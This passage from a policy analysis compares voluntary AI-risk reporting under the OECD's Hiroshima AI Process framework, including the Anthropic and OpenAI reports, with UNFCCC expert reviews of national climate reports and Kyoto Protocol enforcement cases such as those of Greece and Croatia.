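| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | One sentence directing readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its Transparency Hub | Several paragraphs and two lists |
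| Levels of risk | None in the answer | "High" capability requires sufficient safeguards before deployment, and "Critical" capability requires them before further development |
| Other classification | None in the answer | Acceptable, requiring mitigation, or unacceptable, judged by likelihood and impact |
| Types of risk | None in the answer | Eight areas, including model behaviour, national security, privacy and bias |

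OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is the more informative of the two on this point. But a reader can't learn from the answer how capable a model has to be to count as "High", or how likely a harm has to be before OpenAI calls it unacceptable. OpenAI publishes any such definitions in other documents.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers most questions by directing readers to the same website, with a few exceptions such as staff training. On testing, OpenAI described how more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, examined GPT-4o before launch, while Anthropic again named a section of its hub. The only answers readers can compare at a glance are those to the yes/no question on incident reports, and they provide almost no information because both companies answered "yes".

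Anthropic's use of links does not show that it has less to report. Its hub contains a lot of material, and a company that reports under several disclosure schemes has good reason to write things down once. But the linked page, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, has changed since the report. It now includes the company's compliance framework for California's SB 53, a law signed five months after the report. Anyone who follows the links today will read something different from what Anthropic linked to in April 2025, and a later report made of links will not show what changed in between.

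### What the studies found

Bogen and colleagues also surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of the framework's designers, civil society groups and companies. They received 110 responses, with researchers the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in any detail. This figure is rough because the team recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample was not representative. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one author has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The study's main findings are not flattering to large developers, which is some reassurance about bias.

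Its main criticism is that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were piloting. This is a more serious fault than brevity for a reader checking whether a company keeps its promises, because the reader may mistake a plan for a current practice.

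Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions. Many were about whether an organisation does a certain thing, which a company can answer by confirming that it has a policy. They also noticed that some of the companies under the closest public scrutiny, with plenty of staff to write a full report, gave less detail than smaller ones and relied on their own published documents.

The OECD's own analysis of the first 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025), is more positive. Its summary describes many organisations as developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, found that the reports varied widely, which he attributed partly to the unstructured form. He also found that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Since the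 OECD did not verify any of the answers, its analysis is evidence of how companies describe their practices, but only indirect evidence of the practices themselves.

In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues spoke for 30 to 45 minutes with the people who had written the reports at each of 11 companies, seven Japanese and four American. They had approached all 19 organisations that had filed by then. A later version of their presentation, the University of Tokyo's *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), adds Anthropic as a twelfth company.

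Some interviewees had written their reports to show governments that they were ready for regulation, some for the engineers and compliance officers of business customers, and others for the general public. Many said that preparing the report had benefited their company by leading departments to coordinate. Many also found the purpose of some questions unclear and did not know how much detail to give. A few suggested a page limit.

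### Why companies objected to a ranking

In June 2025 Ema and colleagues invited the interviewees to a meeting in Tokyo with officials and academics, and showed them a set of evaluation criteria with a sample ranking of the reports. Some participants objected strongly. The meeting's rules protected speakers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot tell which companies the objectors came from.

The researchers took the objection seriously, warning that simple scores could discourage companies from taking part. They argued that the framework should give companies "credit for transparency efforts" and leave audits to some other mechanism. They have a good case. A 60-page report for engineers and a 10-page one for the public serve different purposes, and a score might well reward length. A company that scores poorly can also stop filing, while competitors that never filed get no score.

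However, a company with weak practices has the same reason to dislike a ranking as a company with good practices and an unusual business. Bogen and colleagues suspected that some companies would resist closer comparison because it might expose gaps. They also pointed out that better companies gain little reputation from filing if nobody can tell their reports from the rest. A voluntary scheme without comparison may therefore keep its weaker members while giving its stronger ones little reason to stay.

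### What changed in 2026

The OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It has 31 questions, many with lettered follow-ups, and combines tick boxes with text answers. Organisations first state whether they are model developers, application developers or deployers, and symbols beside each question show which roles it applies to.

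The questionnaire now has a separate question on AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with some autonomy. Companies that build or use agents are asked to tick the controls they apply, such as limits on which tools an agent may use, human approval for sensitive actions, and logs of what the agent did. Other questions cover emergency controls and the risks that arise when several agents interact.

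The new version also connects the questionnaire to the summit promises for the first time. In question 1A, organisations explain how they define the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable, and a note refers to the Seoul commitments. Those without formal thresholds may describe their decision process instead. Organisations also report whether they publish statistics on how people use their AI, which was one of the two New Delhi pledges. A tick box covers the other pledge, on testing in under-represented languages. This fits The Asia Group's account that companies would report on the New Delhi pledges through the Hiroshima framework.

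By the launch of the new version, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including Amazon and Mistral AI, according to the OECD (2026). *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations considering a report, puts the number at 57. Fewer than half of the organisations on the OECD's list had filed by 19 November, and Amazon and Mistral AI had not.

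Sixteen of the 25 first-round organisations filed again. The other nine, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, had by then gone more than a year without a new report, which is grounds for removal under the OECD's rules, but their old reports were still in the register. Nineteen organisations filed for the first time. Ten of these were French, while none of the first-round filers were, so the launch in Paris under France's G7 presidency seems to have helped. The OECD's next analysis will use the reports it received by 1 September 2026, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

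### The questionnaire beside the climate tables

The new tick boxes bring the questionnaire somewhat closer to the tables that governments fill in under the Paris Agreement, but large differences remain:

| | Climate tables | 2025 questionnaire | 2026 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of answer | Mostly figures in fixed categories | Open text, with one yes/no field | Tick boxes and open text |
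| Baseline and target | A starting point, latest value and target for each NDC indicator | None | None |
| Missing information | A code that gives the reason | No standard code | "Not applicable" on many questions |
| Check of the substance | Expert review | None | None |

Tick boxes let anyone count how many companies report using independent outside testers, which was laborious when each report put that fact in a different place. A tick does not show how many testers there were, which models they saw or what they found. Companies with strict and very loose thresholds for dangerous capabilities can also tick the same box. Readers still have to get these details from the text, and each company decides how long and candid that text is.

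The lack of a baseline matters most from the second report onwards. Suppose a company gave 100 outside testers three months with a model in 2025, and five testers a weekend with its successor in 2026. It could truthfully tick the box for outside testing both times. In a climate table, such a fall would appear as two different numbers in the same row. The change of questionnaire makes comparison even harder, because the 2025 answers do not correspond to the 2026 ones.

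Blank answers are also hard to interpret. An empty box for outside testing may mean that a developer has no outside testers or that it prefers not to disclose them. The codes used in the emissions tables would distinguish these cases. "Not applicable" is a poor substitute because a company can use it to avoid a question. The question on agents has a better option, "Not currently implemented", which a company selects to admit that it builds or uses agents without the listed controls. The OECD could easily add this option to other questions.

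Nobody checks the answers in either version. The OECD warns on its register that organisations alone are responsible for the accuracy of their reports, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. Bogen and colleagues suggested a modest remedy in which companies state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did the audit, when, and what they found.

### The case for an open form

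The OECD had good reasons to keep the form loose. Governments must file climate reports, but poorer ones can get money to prepare them and permission to leave things out. A company that finds the Hiroshima questionnaire too demanding can ignore it, as most Seoul signatories still do. Small companies with no compliance staff would probably be the first to drop out of a stricter scheme. The vague term "advanced AI systems" was also useful. Interviewees told Ema and colleagues that it let them report on AI agents and small language models before the questionnaire had questions about either.

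The OECD values wide participation partly for its own sake. IT-Online reported that Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, argued at the launch of version 2.0 that sharing practices would help firms of all sizes adopt AI. If that is the aim, reports from a Paris transport operator and a legal search company are a success.

The reports do much less to help anyone hold frontier developers to their promises. Of the nineteen newcomers in 2026, only Cohere had signed the Seoul commitments. An open form may well have helped keep Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI participating, but Meta, xAI and Nvidia have not joined after two rounds.

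The OECD could set different levels of detail for different organisations. Bogen and colleagues proposed minimum expectations for some answers, and separate guidance for developers, deployers and small firms. In version 2.0, organisations already declare their role at the start, but this affects only which questions the OECD recommends to them. The OECD could also use the declared role to require figures and dated test results from model developers, while asking no more of a school or a consultancy than it does now.

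## Expert review of the first national reports

A team of outside experts reviews every biennial transparency report, whereas nobody checks what companies write in the Hiroshima questionnaire. The first of these technical expert reviews found real mistakes, including a methane figure about a million times too low. But even many findings may leave readers unsure whether a country will meet its target. The teams that reviewed Portugal and Ghana together made more than 120 findings, none of which visibly changed a conclusion about progress.

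### From the roster to a published report

The UNFCCC secretariat organises the reviews, and experts make the findings. Governments nominate these experts to a UN roster, and the experts train and take examinations on particular parts of a report, such as the inventory. The secretariat then assembles a team run by two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

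A review can take one of four forms:

- In an in-country review, the team visits the country and works with its officials for a week.
- In a centralised review, the team meets in one place, often Bonn, and questions the officials from there.
- In a desk review, the experts work from their own countries.
- In a simplified review, the secretariat checks only the emissions inventory. This happens in years when a developed country owes an inventory but no transparency report.

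The first transparency report calls for an in-country review, but a developing country can use flexibility to choose a centralised one. UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* (2026) on Portugal describes a visit to Lisbon. The UNFCCC report of the same title on Ghana (2026) describes a centralised review:

| Step | Portugal | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
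| Transparency report filed | 30 December 2024 | 28 December 2024 |
| Team | Nine experts, led by reviewers from Slovakia and Egypt | Eight experts, led by reviewers from the United States and Sudan |
| Review week | 23 to 27 March 2026, in Lisbon | 8 to 12 December 2025, in Bonn |
| Draft sent to the government | 20 May 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| Government's comments | 22 June 2026 | 11 August 2026 |
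| Review report published | 6 July 2026 | 4 September 2026 |

The team questions the country before and during the review week, and officials can answer with extra data and documents. The country then has a month to comment on the draft, or three months if it is a developing country using flexibility. The team takes the comments into account "as appropriate", so it decides what the final report says.

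Each finding cites the relevant paragraph of the reporting rules, describes the problem, summarises the country's explanation and ends with a recommendation, an encouragement or both. An outside review of an AI developer could easily use the same layout, which lets readers see the objection and the reply together.

The process is slow. Portugal waited 18 months for its review report and Ghana waited 20, and by then their latest emissions figures, for 2022, were more than three years old. Over six months of Ghana's wait fell between the review week and the draft.

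### What a team may judge

The reporting rules require a review team to check whether a country's report is consistent with them, consider the country's progress towards its NDC and any support it has provided, and identify areas for improvement. The team must also help developing countries work out where they lack capacity.

Expert review teams may not judge the adequacy of a country's NDC, its domestic policies, the indicators it has chosen to track its NDC, or the amount of support it gives. They may still conclude that a country is on track for its target.

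Reviewers sometimes come close to judging domestic policy. The team that reviewed Portugal's report noted that "more ambitious and effective action" would probably be needed in sectors such as transport and agriculture. This is one of the more useful remarks in its review.

When a developing country uses flexibility, the review team may not question whether the country needs it, but can check that it followed the procedure. The lead reviewers of all the teams meet once a year to agree on how to handle such cases, and UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 2nd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2025) gives examples. If a country uses flexibility to report emissions data that are three years old, the team should make no comment, but if the data are four years old, it should issue a recommendation. If the country uses flexibility to leave out projections, the team should only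 encourage it to supply them. The team should issue a recommendation if the country does not state its capacity constraint or when it expects to overcome it.

### What the reviewers found in Portugal

The addendum to UNFCCC's report on Portugal (2026) lists 46 areas of improvement. Forty-two include a recommendation, and four of those also include an encouragement. The other four contain only an encouragement. Some findings involve more than one fault, but sorted by the main one they look roughly like this:

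| Main fault | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Method, data or trend not explained | 20 | No source for the number of foreign tourists used to estimate emissions from wastewater |
| Wrong, doubtful or mismatched figure | 8 | Growth rates for perennial crops applied in reverse order of age |
| Information missing | 6 | No estimate of what any single policy achieved |
| Emissions or money in the wrong place | 6 | Burning of vineyard and orchard residues listed under waste |
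| Source or gas left out | 3 | Home composting |
| Weak staffing or quality control | 2 | Long-serving inventory experts who left without being replaced |
| Blank cells or wrong codes | 1 | "NO" (not occurring) used where "NE" (not estimated) was correct |
| Whole table missing | 0 | |
| Unclear indicator | 0 | |

The largest group of findings concerns missing explanations. Portugal had often made defensible choices without explaining them in its report, and its officials gave the reasons during the review week. For example, the team asked why Portugal used a correction factor of 0.6 for methane from unmanaged rubbish dumps. Officials replied that they assumed half the dumps were deep (factor 0.8) and half shallow (factor 0.4). The team recommended that Portugal publish that assumption and its source.

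Some findings are pedantic. Portugal showed that emissions from home composting were too small to matter under the rules, but the review team replied that the exemption applies only to whole categories, and home composting is part of a larger one. Portugal also blamed a fault in the UN's reporting tool for some missing explanations of codes, but still received a recommendation.

The least accurate figure was for methane from refining and storing oil. Portugal's table listed these emissions as 0.0000002628 kilotonnes in 2022, or about a quarter of a kilogram. The team applied the standard emission factor to the amount of crude oil in the same table and got a higher result. Portugal then told the team that its refineries process 11 to 17 million cubic metres of crude a year. At the standard factor of about 22 grams of methane per cubic metre, that amounts to 240 to 370 tonnes, roughly a million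 times the reported figure.

The correction adds less than 0.02 per cent to Portugal's total emissions, but the check itself is more interesting, because the team could do it with a published factor and one piece of data from Portugal. Reviewers could recalculate a result in an AI developer's risk report this way only if the developer disclosed the inputs and there was an accepted method for combining them.

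### Whether the findings changed any figures

The recommendations apply to the next transparency report or inventory unless the review team specifies otherwise, and none required Portugal to correct the transparency report under review. Portugal also files an inventory every year, so some of its corrections appeared there before the review report came out.

Others had found several of the larger errors before the expert team did. While preparing its 2025 inventory, Portugal noticed a sharp drop in its figures for limestone and dolomite fertiliser and asked its statistics office about it. It discovered that the units had been mixed up for every year from 1990 to 2022, which had led it to greatly overestimate the emissions. Portugal had reported 194,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from this source for 2022, about a third of one per cent of the national total, so even a large correction will hardly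 change that total.

In another error, Portugal based its estimates for the gases in fire extinguishers from 2011 onwards on an average that included one unusually high year. After a question from a separate review of its inventory in 2025, Portugal collected better data, which substantially lowered the estimates from 2018.

Portugal had also corrected the land-use spreadsheet by the time the team arrived. The spreadsheet had applied the growth rates of one-year-old crops to 20-year-old ones, and vice versa. Since young plants grow faster, this exaggerated how much carbon the older crops were absorbing. Two other mistakes affected the same estimates, one of which was entering data on total plant matter as if it were pure carbon. The addendum confirms that Portugal overestimated the carbon its crops and shrubland absorbed, but it gives neither the old nor the new figure, so readers can't tell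 whether the error was trivial or the most important one in the inventory.

The expert team was only partly responsible for the corrections, but the review put all of this on the public record, and the team's questions may have led Portugal to explain corrections it would otherwise have made without comment.

The treatment of climate finance is less reassuring. Portugal reported $5.07 million through multilateral channels for 2021 and 2022 and labelled it climate-specific in its tables. Officials told the review team that the money was mostly "core-general", meaning Portugal had paid it into the institutions' general budgets. The team recommended that Portugal label it correctly next time, but the team's own summary table still lists the whole $5.07 million as climate-specific.

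Portugal has no separate NDC, and the lead reviewers decided in 2025 that teams should assess the EU's joint target only once, in the EU's review. Portugal's review could therefore hardly have changed a conclusion about progress. The team reviewing Portugal quoted the EU review's conclusion that the EU is on track as long as it fully implements its laws for 2030 and the related investment follows. The team added that in sectors outside the EU's carbon market, Portugal's emissions were 6.2 per cent below their legal limit in 2021 and 2.6 per cent below in 2022.

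The team also credited Portugal's policies with contributing to significant emission cuts. Portugal had entered "NE" (not estimated) for the effect of every policy, so the evidence was mainly that emissions had fallen, by 40.9 per cent in the energy sector between 2005 and 2022. The claim is plausible, since Portugal stopped burning coal and built a lot of renewable power, but it doesn't show which policies were effective.

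### Ghana's longer list

Ghana's report drew 77 findings with recommendations, against Portugal's 42:

| Part of the report | Portugal | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions inventory | 32 | 62 |
| Progress towards the NDC | 2 | 15 |
| Support provided to others | 8 | Does not apply |

The numbering of Ghana's findings skips 14 items. The numbers skipped for Portugal correspond exactly to the findings that contain only an encouragement, so Ghana probably received at least 14 such findings.

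Of Ghana's 62 inventory findings, 24 concern methods and data that Ghana did not explain well enough, mostly in agriculture and waste. Another 19 concern completeness, such as missing estimates, while Portugal had only two completeness findings. Eight concern the choice of method and four the treatment of uncertainty. The rest concern quality control, institutions, consistency over time and the analysis of which sources matter most. Ghana filed both sets of common tables on time. Its main review report has no separate heading for arithmetic errors.

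The number of findings is a poor measure of a report's quality. One review team might write a single finding about undocumented waste data where another writes nine. Portugal had also prepared inventories under stricter rules for years, so it would be surprising if Ghana had done as well on its first report under the Paris framework.

Seven more recommendations concern the information that Ghana uses to track its NDC. Ghana has pledged to cut emissions in 2030 by 64 million tonnes compared with a "business as usual" forecast. It intends to achieve 24.6 million tonnes of this unconditionally, through nine policies, and the other 39.4 million through 25 policies that are conditional. To measure progress, it adds up the estimated savings from each policy:

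| Part of the target | Saved in 2022 (million tonnes) | Target for 2030 (million tonnes) | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 13.2 | 24.6 | 54 per cent |
| Conditional | 15.5 | 39.4 | 39 per cent |
| Total | 28.7 | 64.0 | 45 per cent |

The team noted that Ghana still had to cut emissions by 35.3 million tonnes, but that there were too few years of data to assess its progress properly. The report covered only the first two years of the NDC, which runs from 2021 to 2030, so fixing all 77 problems would not have given the team enough data.

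Ghana's figures for individual policies are puzzling. Seven of the 12 key policies listed in the main review report cut emissions more in 2022 than Ghana expects them to in 2030. Recovering gas from oil fields, for example, saved 610,000 tonnes in 2022 but is expected to save only about 12,000 in 2030. Composting saved 3.7 million tonnes in 2022, and Ghana expects 1.1 million in 2030. By contrast, international carbon trading saved 12,000 tonnes in 2022 and is expected to save 24 million in 2030. There may be good explanations, such as different methods of calculating the 2022 and 2030 figures, but the main report reprints the numbers without giving any. Ghana measures its progress by adding up policy savings, so readers would want an explanation before relying on the 45 per cent figure.

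### What the lead reviewers decided in May 2026

By 2026 the review teams had seen enough awkward cases to need a common way of handling them. Their lead reviewers met in Bonn that May and agreed on guidance for eight issues, which the UNFCCC published in *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026).

Missing tables were one of these issues. A country that leaves out its emissions tables should receive a recommendation, and so should a developed country that describes its support only in prose. For missing tables on progress, whether a country should receive a recommendation depends on which provision of the rules applies. A table in the wrong format counts as missing, and a late one may too. The lead reviewers sensibly said that a country should not receive a recommendation for preparing the right tables without the UN's software tool.

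The guidance on conditional targets leaves more to governments. Countries with such targets often do not spell out how much foreign support they need. The lead reviewers decided that a team should not judge whether the conditions have been met. The country states this itself, and its statement determines what the team does next:

| What the country states | What the team does |
|---|---|
| The conditions were fully met | Assesses progress as for any other target |
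| The conditions were partly met or not met | Does not assess progress, and notes that it still depends on the conditions |
| It would like an assessment in any case | Assesses progress alongside the unconditional target |
| Nothing clear | Asks the country and recommends that it explain in the next report |

This is fair to a country that never received the support it asked for. It also lets a government that is behind on a conditional target easily avoid assessment. Ghana's review report, published four months after the meeting, gives progress towards the combined target but does not identify which of these cases applied.

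The lead reviewers had to reconcile two rules on projections. One forbids teams from using projections to assess progress towards an NDC, unless the country uses a projection as its baseline. The other requires countries to provide projections of the indicators that "determine progress". They concluded that countries must supply the projections, but teams must not use them to assess progress. If a country's target is a cut relative to forecast emissions, as Ghana's is, a team may compare actual emissions with that forecast, but may not use a projection of future emissions to judge whether the country will meet the target.

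Ghana's review shows the effect of this rule. Ghana projected emissions in 2030 of 99.4 million tonnes without climate policies and 55.9 million with all existing and planned ones, and the team printed both figures. The difference is 43.5 million tonnes, about 20 million short of the 64 million in the NDC. The comparison is rough, because Ghana's NDC excludes agriculture and relies heavily on carbon trading, and its baseline may differ from the projection without policies. It is still the obvious comparison, but the team noted only that it had not used the projections to consider progress.

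The ban is partly justified because projections depend on assumptions about growth and fuel prices, which a government can adjust in its favor. But review teams already check whether countries explain their projections, and they could attach the same caveats to a comparison.

The lead reviewers failed to agree on two other issues: how to consider progress when a country has several relevant indicators, and what to do when one report covers more than one NDC. UN Climate Change's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* (2026) explains that teams had reviewed progress towards NDCs differently because countries approach it in so many ways. Different teams may therefore have treated similar reports differently.

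### The backlog and what it costs

The secretariat reportedly ran 29 reviews with 225 experts in the first half of 2025. It had completed 50 by the end of that year, according to EnviroNews Nigeria, and one count put the total at 84 by 10 July 2026. Countries had filed 140 first reports by mid-November 2025, so dozens were probably still waiting for a review in the summer of 2026. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, so the secretariat will start reviewing them before it has finished the first.

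The delay makes the reviews less useful. Ghana received its findings less than four months before its second report was due, and some of them require new data that no ministry could collect in that time. A country first reviewed in 2027 will have to write its second report without any review findings.

Reviews take a lot of expert time. UNFCCC (2025) counted 335 "expert participations" by 30 September 2025, probably including some experts more than once. At eight experts per team, separate reviews of 140 reports would need about 1,120 participations every two years. Experts also have to prepare before the review week and finish the report afterwards. The lead reviewers asked governments to release their experts from other duties for the whole process. Many of these experts presumably also work on their own country's reports, which are due on the same day as everyone else's.

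Funding is also uncertain, because the secretariat's plans for the rest of 2026 and for 2027 depend on extra contributions. The lead reviewers asked developed countries, and any others that could afford it, to provide these contributions and to pay for their own experts' participation. Such concerns predate the reviews. Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process*, proposed changes a few months after governments adopted the reporting rules.

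The secretariat has found some ways to save effort. In Kigali in May 2026, it held the first joint review of a group of least developed countries, and the lead reviewers want it to offer joint reviews to other least developed countries and to small island states. It also keeps a database of issues from past reviews so that teams don't have to solve each problem from scratch. For the simplified reviews of 2027, it will check only the latest five years of each inventory for consistency. It may also test AI tools for some of the work, if it can afford them.

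### Why governments keep the reviews gentle

EnviroNews Nigeria (2025) reported that the secretariat intended to make reviews more efficient while keeping them facilitative, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty. One argument for this approach is that it will keep countries taking part, whereas a harsher system might have had far fewer members.

Portugal's review is some evidence that a gentle process also encourages candour. Portuguese officials told the review team that experienced staff had left, that nobody had independently checked the inventory, and that a spreadsheet had worked backwards. They also could not explain why their waste figures differed from those of the EU's statistics office. Portugal even volunteered for a review of its reporting on adaptation. Officials who expected a penalty for each error would have had good reason to say less. However, Portugal has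 been through many reviews and may be unusually relaxed about them.

The other argument is that reviews help countries build capacity. Ghana's review report ends with a list of what the country needs, such as better data on waste and stronger quality control, which gives Ghana something specific to show donors. Ghana estimated that its reporting needs would cost $1.42 million for 2025 to 2027, but the review team had no authority to review that figure and no money to offer. Earlier lists also varied in usefulness. The lead reviewers found that teams had identified and ranked needs inconsistently, and told the teams to agree with each country on a shorter list in order of priority.

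It is hard to say how much participation depends on the review being gentle, because countries have to file reports regardless and developing countries can get money to prepare them. There is also no comparable group of countries that faces a stricter version of the review.

The defence also justifies some restrictions better than others. Protecting countries from penalties may well make them more honest with reviewers. But stopping a review team from comparing a government's forecast with its own target only keeps an unwelcome comparison out of the report, which includes both numbers anyway.

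## What Kyoto-era reviews and independent measurement caught

Unlike today's review teams under the Paris Agreement, expert reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol could replace a country's figure with their own and refer the country to a committee that could punish it. Governments that came before this committee mostly fixed their emissions accounts within about a year. The threat of punishment did much less to reduce emissions, and Canada, which was clearly going to miss its target, withdrew from the Protocol. Even these reviewers relied largely on the data each country gave them.

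### What Kyoto's reviewers could do

Each country with a Kyoto target had an emissions allowance for the five years from 2008 to 2012. The allowance was its emissions in a base year, usually 1990, multiplied by its target percentage and then by five. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year and had a target of 92 per cent could therefore emit 460 million tonnes over the period. Each country held one unit for each tonne of its allowance and could trade units with other countries. At the end of the period, it had to "retire", or take out of circulation, enough units to cover its emissions.

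A country could therefore profit from mistakes in its inventory. Overstating base-year emissions gave it a larger allowance, and leaving out an emissions source in 2010 reduced the number of units it had to retire. If an estimate was missing or did not follow the agreed methods, reviewers could calculate a replacement, called an adjustment. If the country disagreed with the adjustment, the Protocol's Compliance Committee resolved the dispute.

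Reviewers could also list an unresolved problem with a mandatory requirement as a "question of implementation", which went to the same committee. UNFCCC (2005) gives the committee's purpose as to "facilitate, promote and enforce compliance". Its facilitative branch gave advice. Its enforcement branch dealt with the targets and with the accounting and reporting behind them, and it had some real penalties:

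- It could declare a country non-compliant and demand a plan to fix the problem.
- It could suspend the country from emissions trading and from the schemes for earning units through projects abroad.
- If a country exceeded its allowance, it could deduct 1.3 tonnes from the next allowance for every tonne of excess, and stop the country from selling units.

Governments kept only a narrow right of appeal. According to Climate Action Network (2021), an alliance of environmental groups, a country found to have exceeded its target could appeal only on the grounds that it had been denied due process, and overturning the decision took a three-quarters majority of the Parties. Even this limited right was a concession to developing countries, which did not want the branch to be fully independent of governments.

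### Greece loses its trading rights

Greece filed the report that would set its allowance on time, in December 2006, and six experts went to Athens the following April. UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Greece* (2007) describes how they recalculated emissions from fuel burned in power stations, industry, road transport and other sectors. Their total for the base year was 3.7 per cent lower than Greece's:

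| Million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | Greece's figure | Reviewers' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Base-year emissions | 111.1 | 107.0 |
| Allowance for 2008 to 2012 | 694.1 | 668.7 |
| Average allowance per year | 138.8 | 133.7 |

Under the EU's joint target, Greece could emit 25 per cent more than in its base year. Its five-year allowance was 6.25 times its base-year emissions, so lowering the base-year figure by about 4 million tonnes cut the allowance by 25 million. Greece had reported emissions of 137.6 million tonnes for 2004, just below the yearly average of the original allowance and just above that of the corrected one. The same faults may have affected the 2004 figure. Greece missed the deadline for accepting or rejecting the adjustments, which counted as acceptance under the rules.

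The suspension came from a different problem, a change of staff. The National Observatory of Athens had prepared the inventory under a contract that ended in 2007, and the environment ministry was taking over the work. According to a UNFCCC presentation on the case, the diagram in Greece's report no longer matched the actual system. The reviewers asked to meet the new staff, but no meeting took place. They could not tell whether the new staff knew how to do the job, so they referred the question to the committee.

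The enforcement branch held a hearing in March 2008 and took advice from four experts, two of them from the review team. By then Greece had handed part of the work to another contractor, so the same doubts arose again. It had also filed its previous inventory seven months late. Greece pointed to progress and filed its next inventory on time that April, but the branch found this insufficient. On 17 April it voted eight to one to adopt UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2008), which declared Greece non-compliant, suspended it from the trading schemes and gave it three months to submit a plan. It was the first such ruling since the Protocol took effect, according to The Irish Times' *Greece suspended from carbon trading*.

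Greece submitted a plan in July. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) records that the branch asked for a better one in October. Meanwhile, a new review team visited Greece and this time met the staff. It found that the former inventory team had handed over its data, that the ministry had named substitutes to cover staff turnover, and that the latest inventory was much better than earlier ones. The branch restored Greece's rights on 13 November through UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008), just under seven months after suspending them.

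The remedy fitted the fault well because Greece had to show that it had a working inventory team to regain its trading rights. It had good reason to want them back, since it was so close to its emissions allowance that it might need to buy units. When Portugal recently told its Paris reviewers about a similar loss of experienced inventory staff, they gave it a recommendation for its next report.

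### The other cases

The UNFCCC lists twelve enforcement cases, including two against Ukraine. Most of the outcomes below come from the Compliance Committee's annual reports to the Conference of the Parties, chiefly UNFCCC (2011, 2012, 2021).

| Country | Problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | Inventory system in transition | Suspended April 2008, restored November 2008 |
| Canada | Accounting and reporting rules | Case opened May 2008 |
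| Croatia | Extra tonnes added to the base year | Found in breach November 2009, trading rights restored February 2012 |
| Bulgaria | Inventory system | Found in breach June 2010, trading rights restored February 2011 |
| Romania | Inventory system | Suspended August 2011, restored July 2012 |
| Ukraine | Inventory system | Suspended October 2011, restored March 2012 |
| Lithuania | Inventory system | Suspended December 2011, restored October 2012 |
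| Slovakia | Inventory system and some estimates | Found in breach August 2012 but kept its trading rights, resolved July 2013 |
| Ukraine | Late final report, too few units retired | Found in breach September 2016, resolved September 2017 |
| Monaco | Late inventories | Found in breach August 2018, resolved February 2021 |
| Kazakhstan | Inventory system, no registry of units | Found in breach January 2021, still open that September |
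| Liechtenstein | No units retired | Found in breach February 2025, resolved September 2025 |

Croatia fought hardest. It had added 3.5 million tonnes to its base-year emissions, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol*, and argued that a decision under the parent treaty allowed this. The reviewers and the branch disagreed. Croatia appealed to the other governments and refused to submit a plan in the meantime. It withdrew the appeal in August 2011, before the governments had finished considering it. That December, after a dispute of more than two years, Croatia accepted the reviewers' calculation, and it regained its rights six weeks later.

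The branch did not always side with the reviewers. In Slovakia's case, it rejected their adjustments for road transport but upheld those for fluorinated gases, which industry uses in refrigeration and other equipment. A country could therefore contest an adjustment, which matters if reviewers are to have the power to overrule its figures.

Kazakhstan's case was more unusual. It had taken part voluntarily in Kyoto's second period, from 2013 to 2020, without accepting the amendment that created that period. Voluntary participation ended on 31 December 2020, two weeks before the branch's final decision, but the branch reasoned that the Protocol's reporting articles still applied. By September 2021 Kazakhstan had filed two progress reports, and the branch welcomed its progress.

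The system was also slow and short of people. Of the 38 review reports on inventories filed in 2010, 18 came out more than a year after the filing deadline, and some of those took over 17 months. The committee treated this as a problem, yet Portugal and Ghana still waited more than a year for their first reviews under the Paris Agreement. The enforcement branch often lacked a quorum and had to collect votes electronically. Ukraine once asked it to postpone a meeting because the same officials had to host a review team that week, but the request did not get enough votes.

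### Two countries that missed their targets on paper

Two countries did break the rule on the target itself, but both had units to spare. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties, Ukraine did not retire enough units to cover its emissions in the first period. But Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine uses 43% of green house gas emission quota in 2008-2012* reported that the country had used only 43 per cent of its allowance of 4.6 billion tonnes. The allowance was so large that it required no cuts, and the review process could not reduce it once the base year was correct.

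Liechtenstein retired no units for the second period. It blamed staff changes, gaps in knowledge and trouble with its registry access. UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2025) applied the full penalty, although the branch accepted that Liechtenstein held more than enough units. The required amount was 1,558,777 tonnes, so a deduction of 1.3 times the excess would come to about 2.03 million tonnes, but there is no third Kyoto period to deduct it from. Liechtenstein trained its staff and wrote new procedures, and the branch arranged for it to retire the units as an exception that September. UNFCCC's *Decision on resolution of the question of implementation with respect to Liechtenstein* (2025) closed the case two weeks later.

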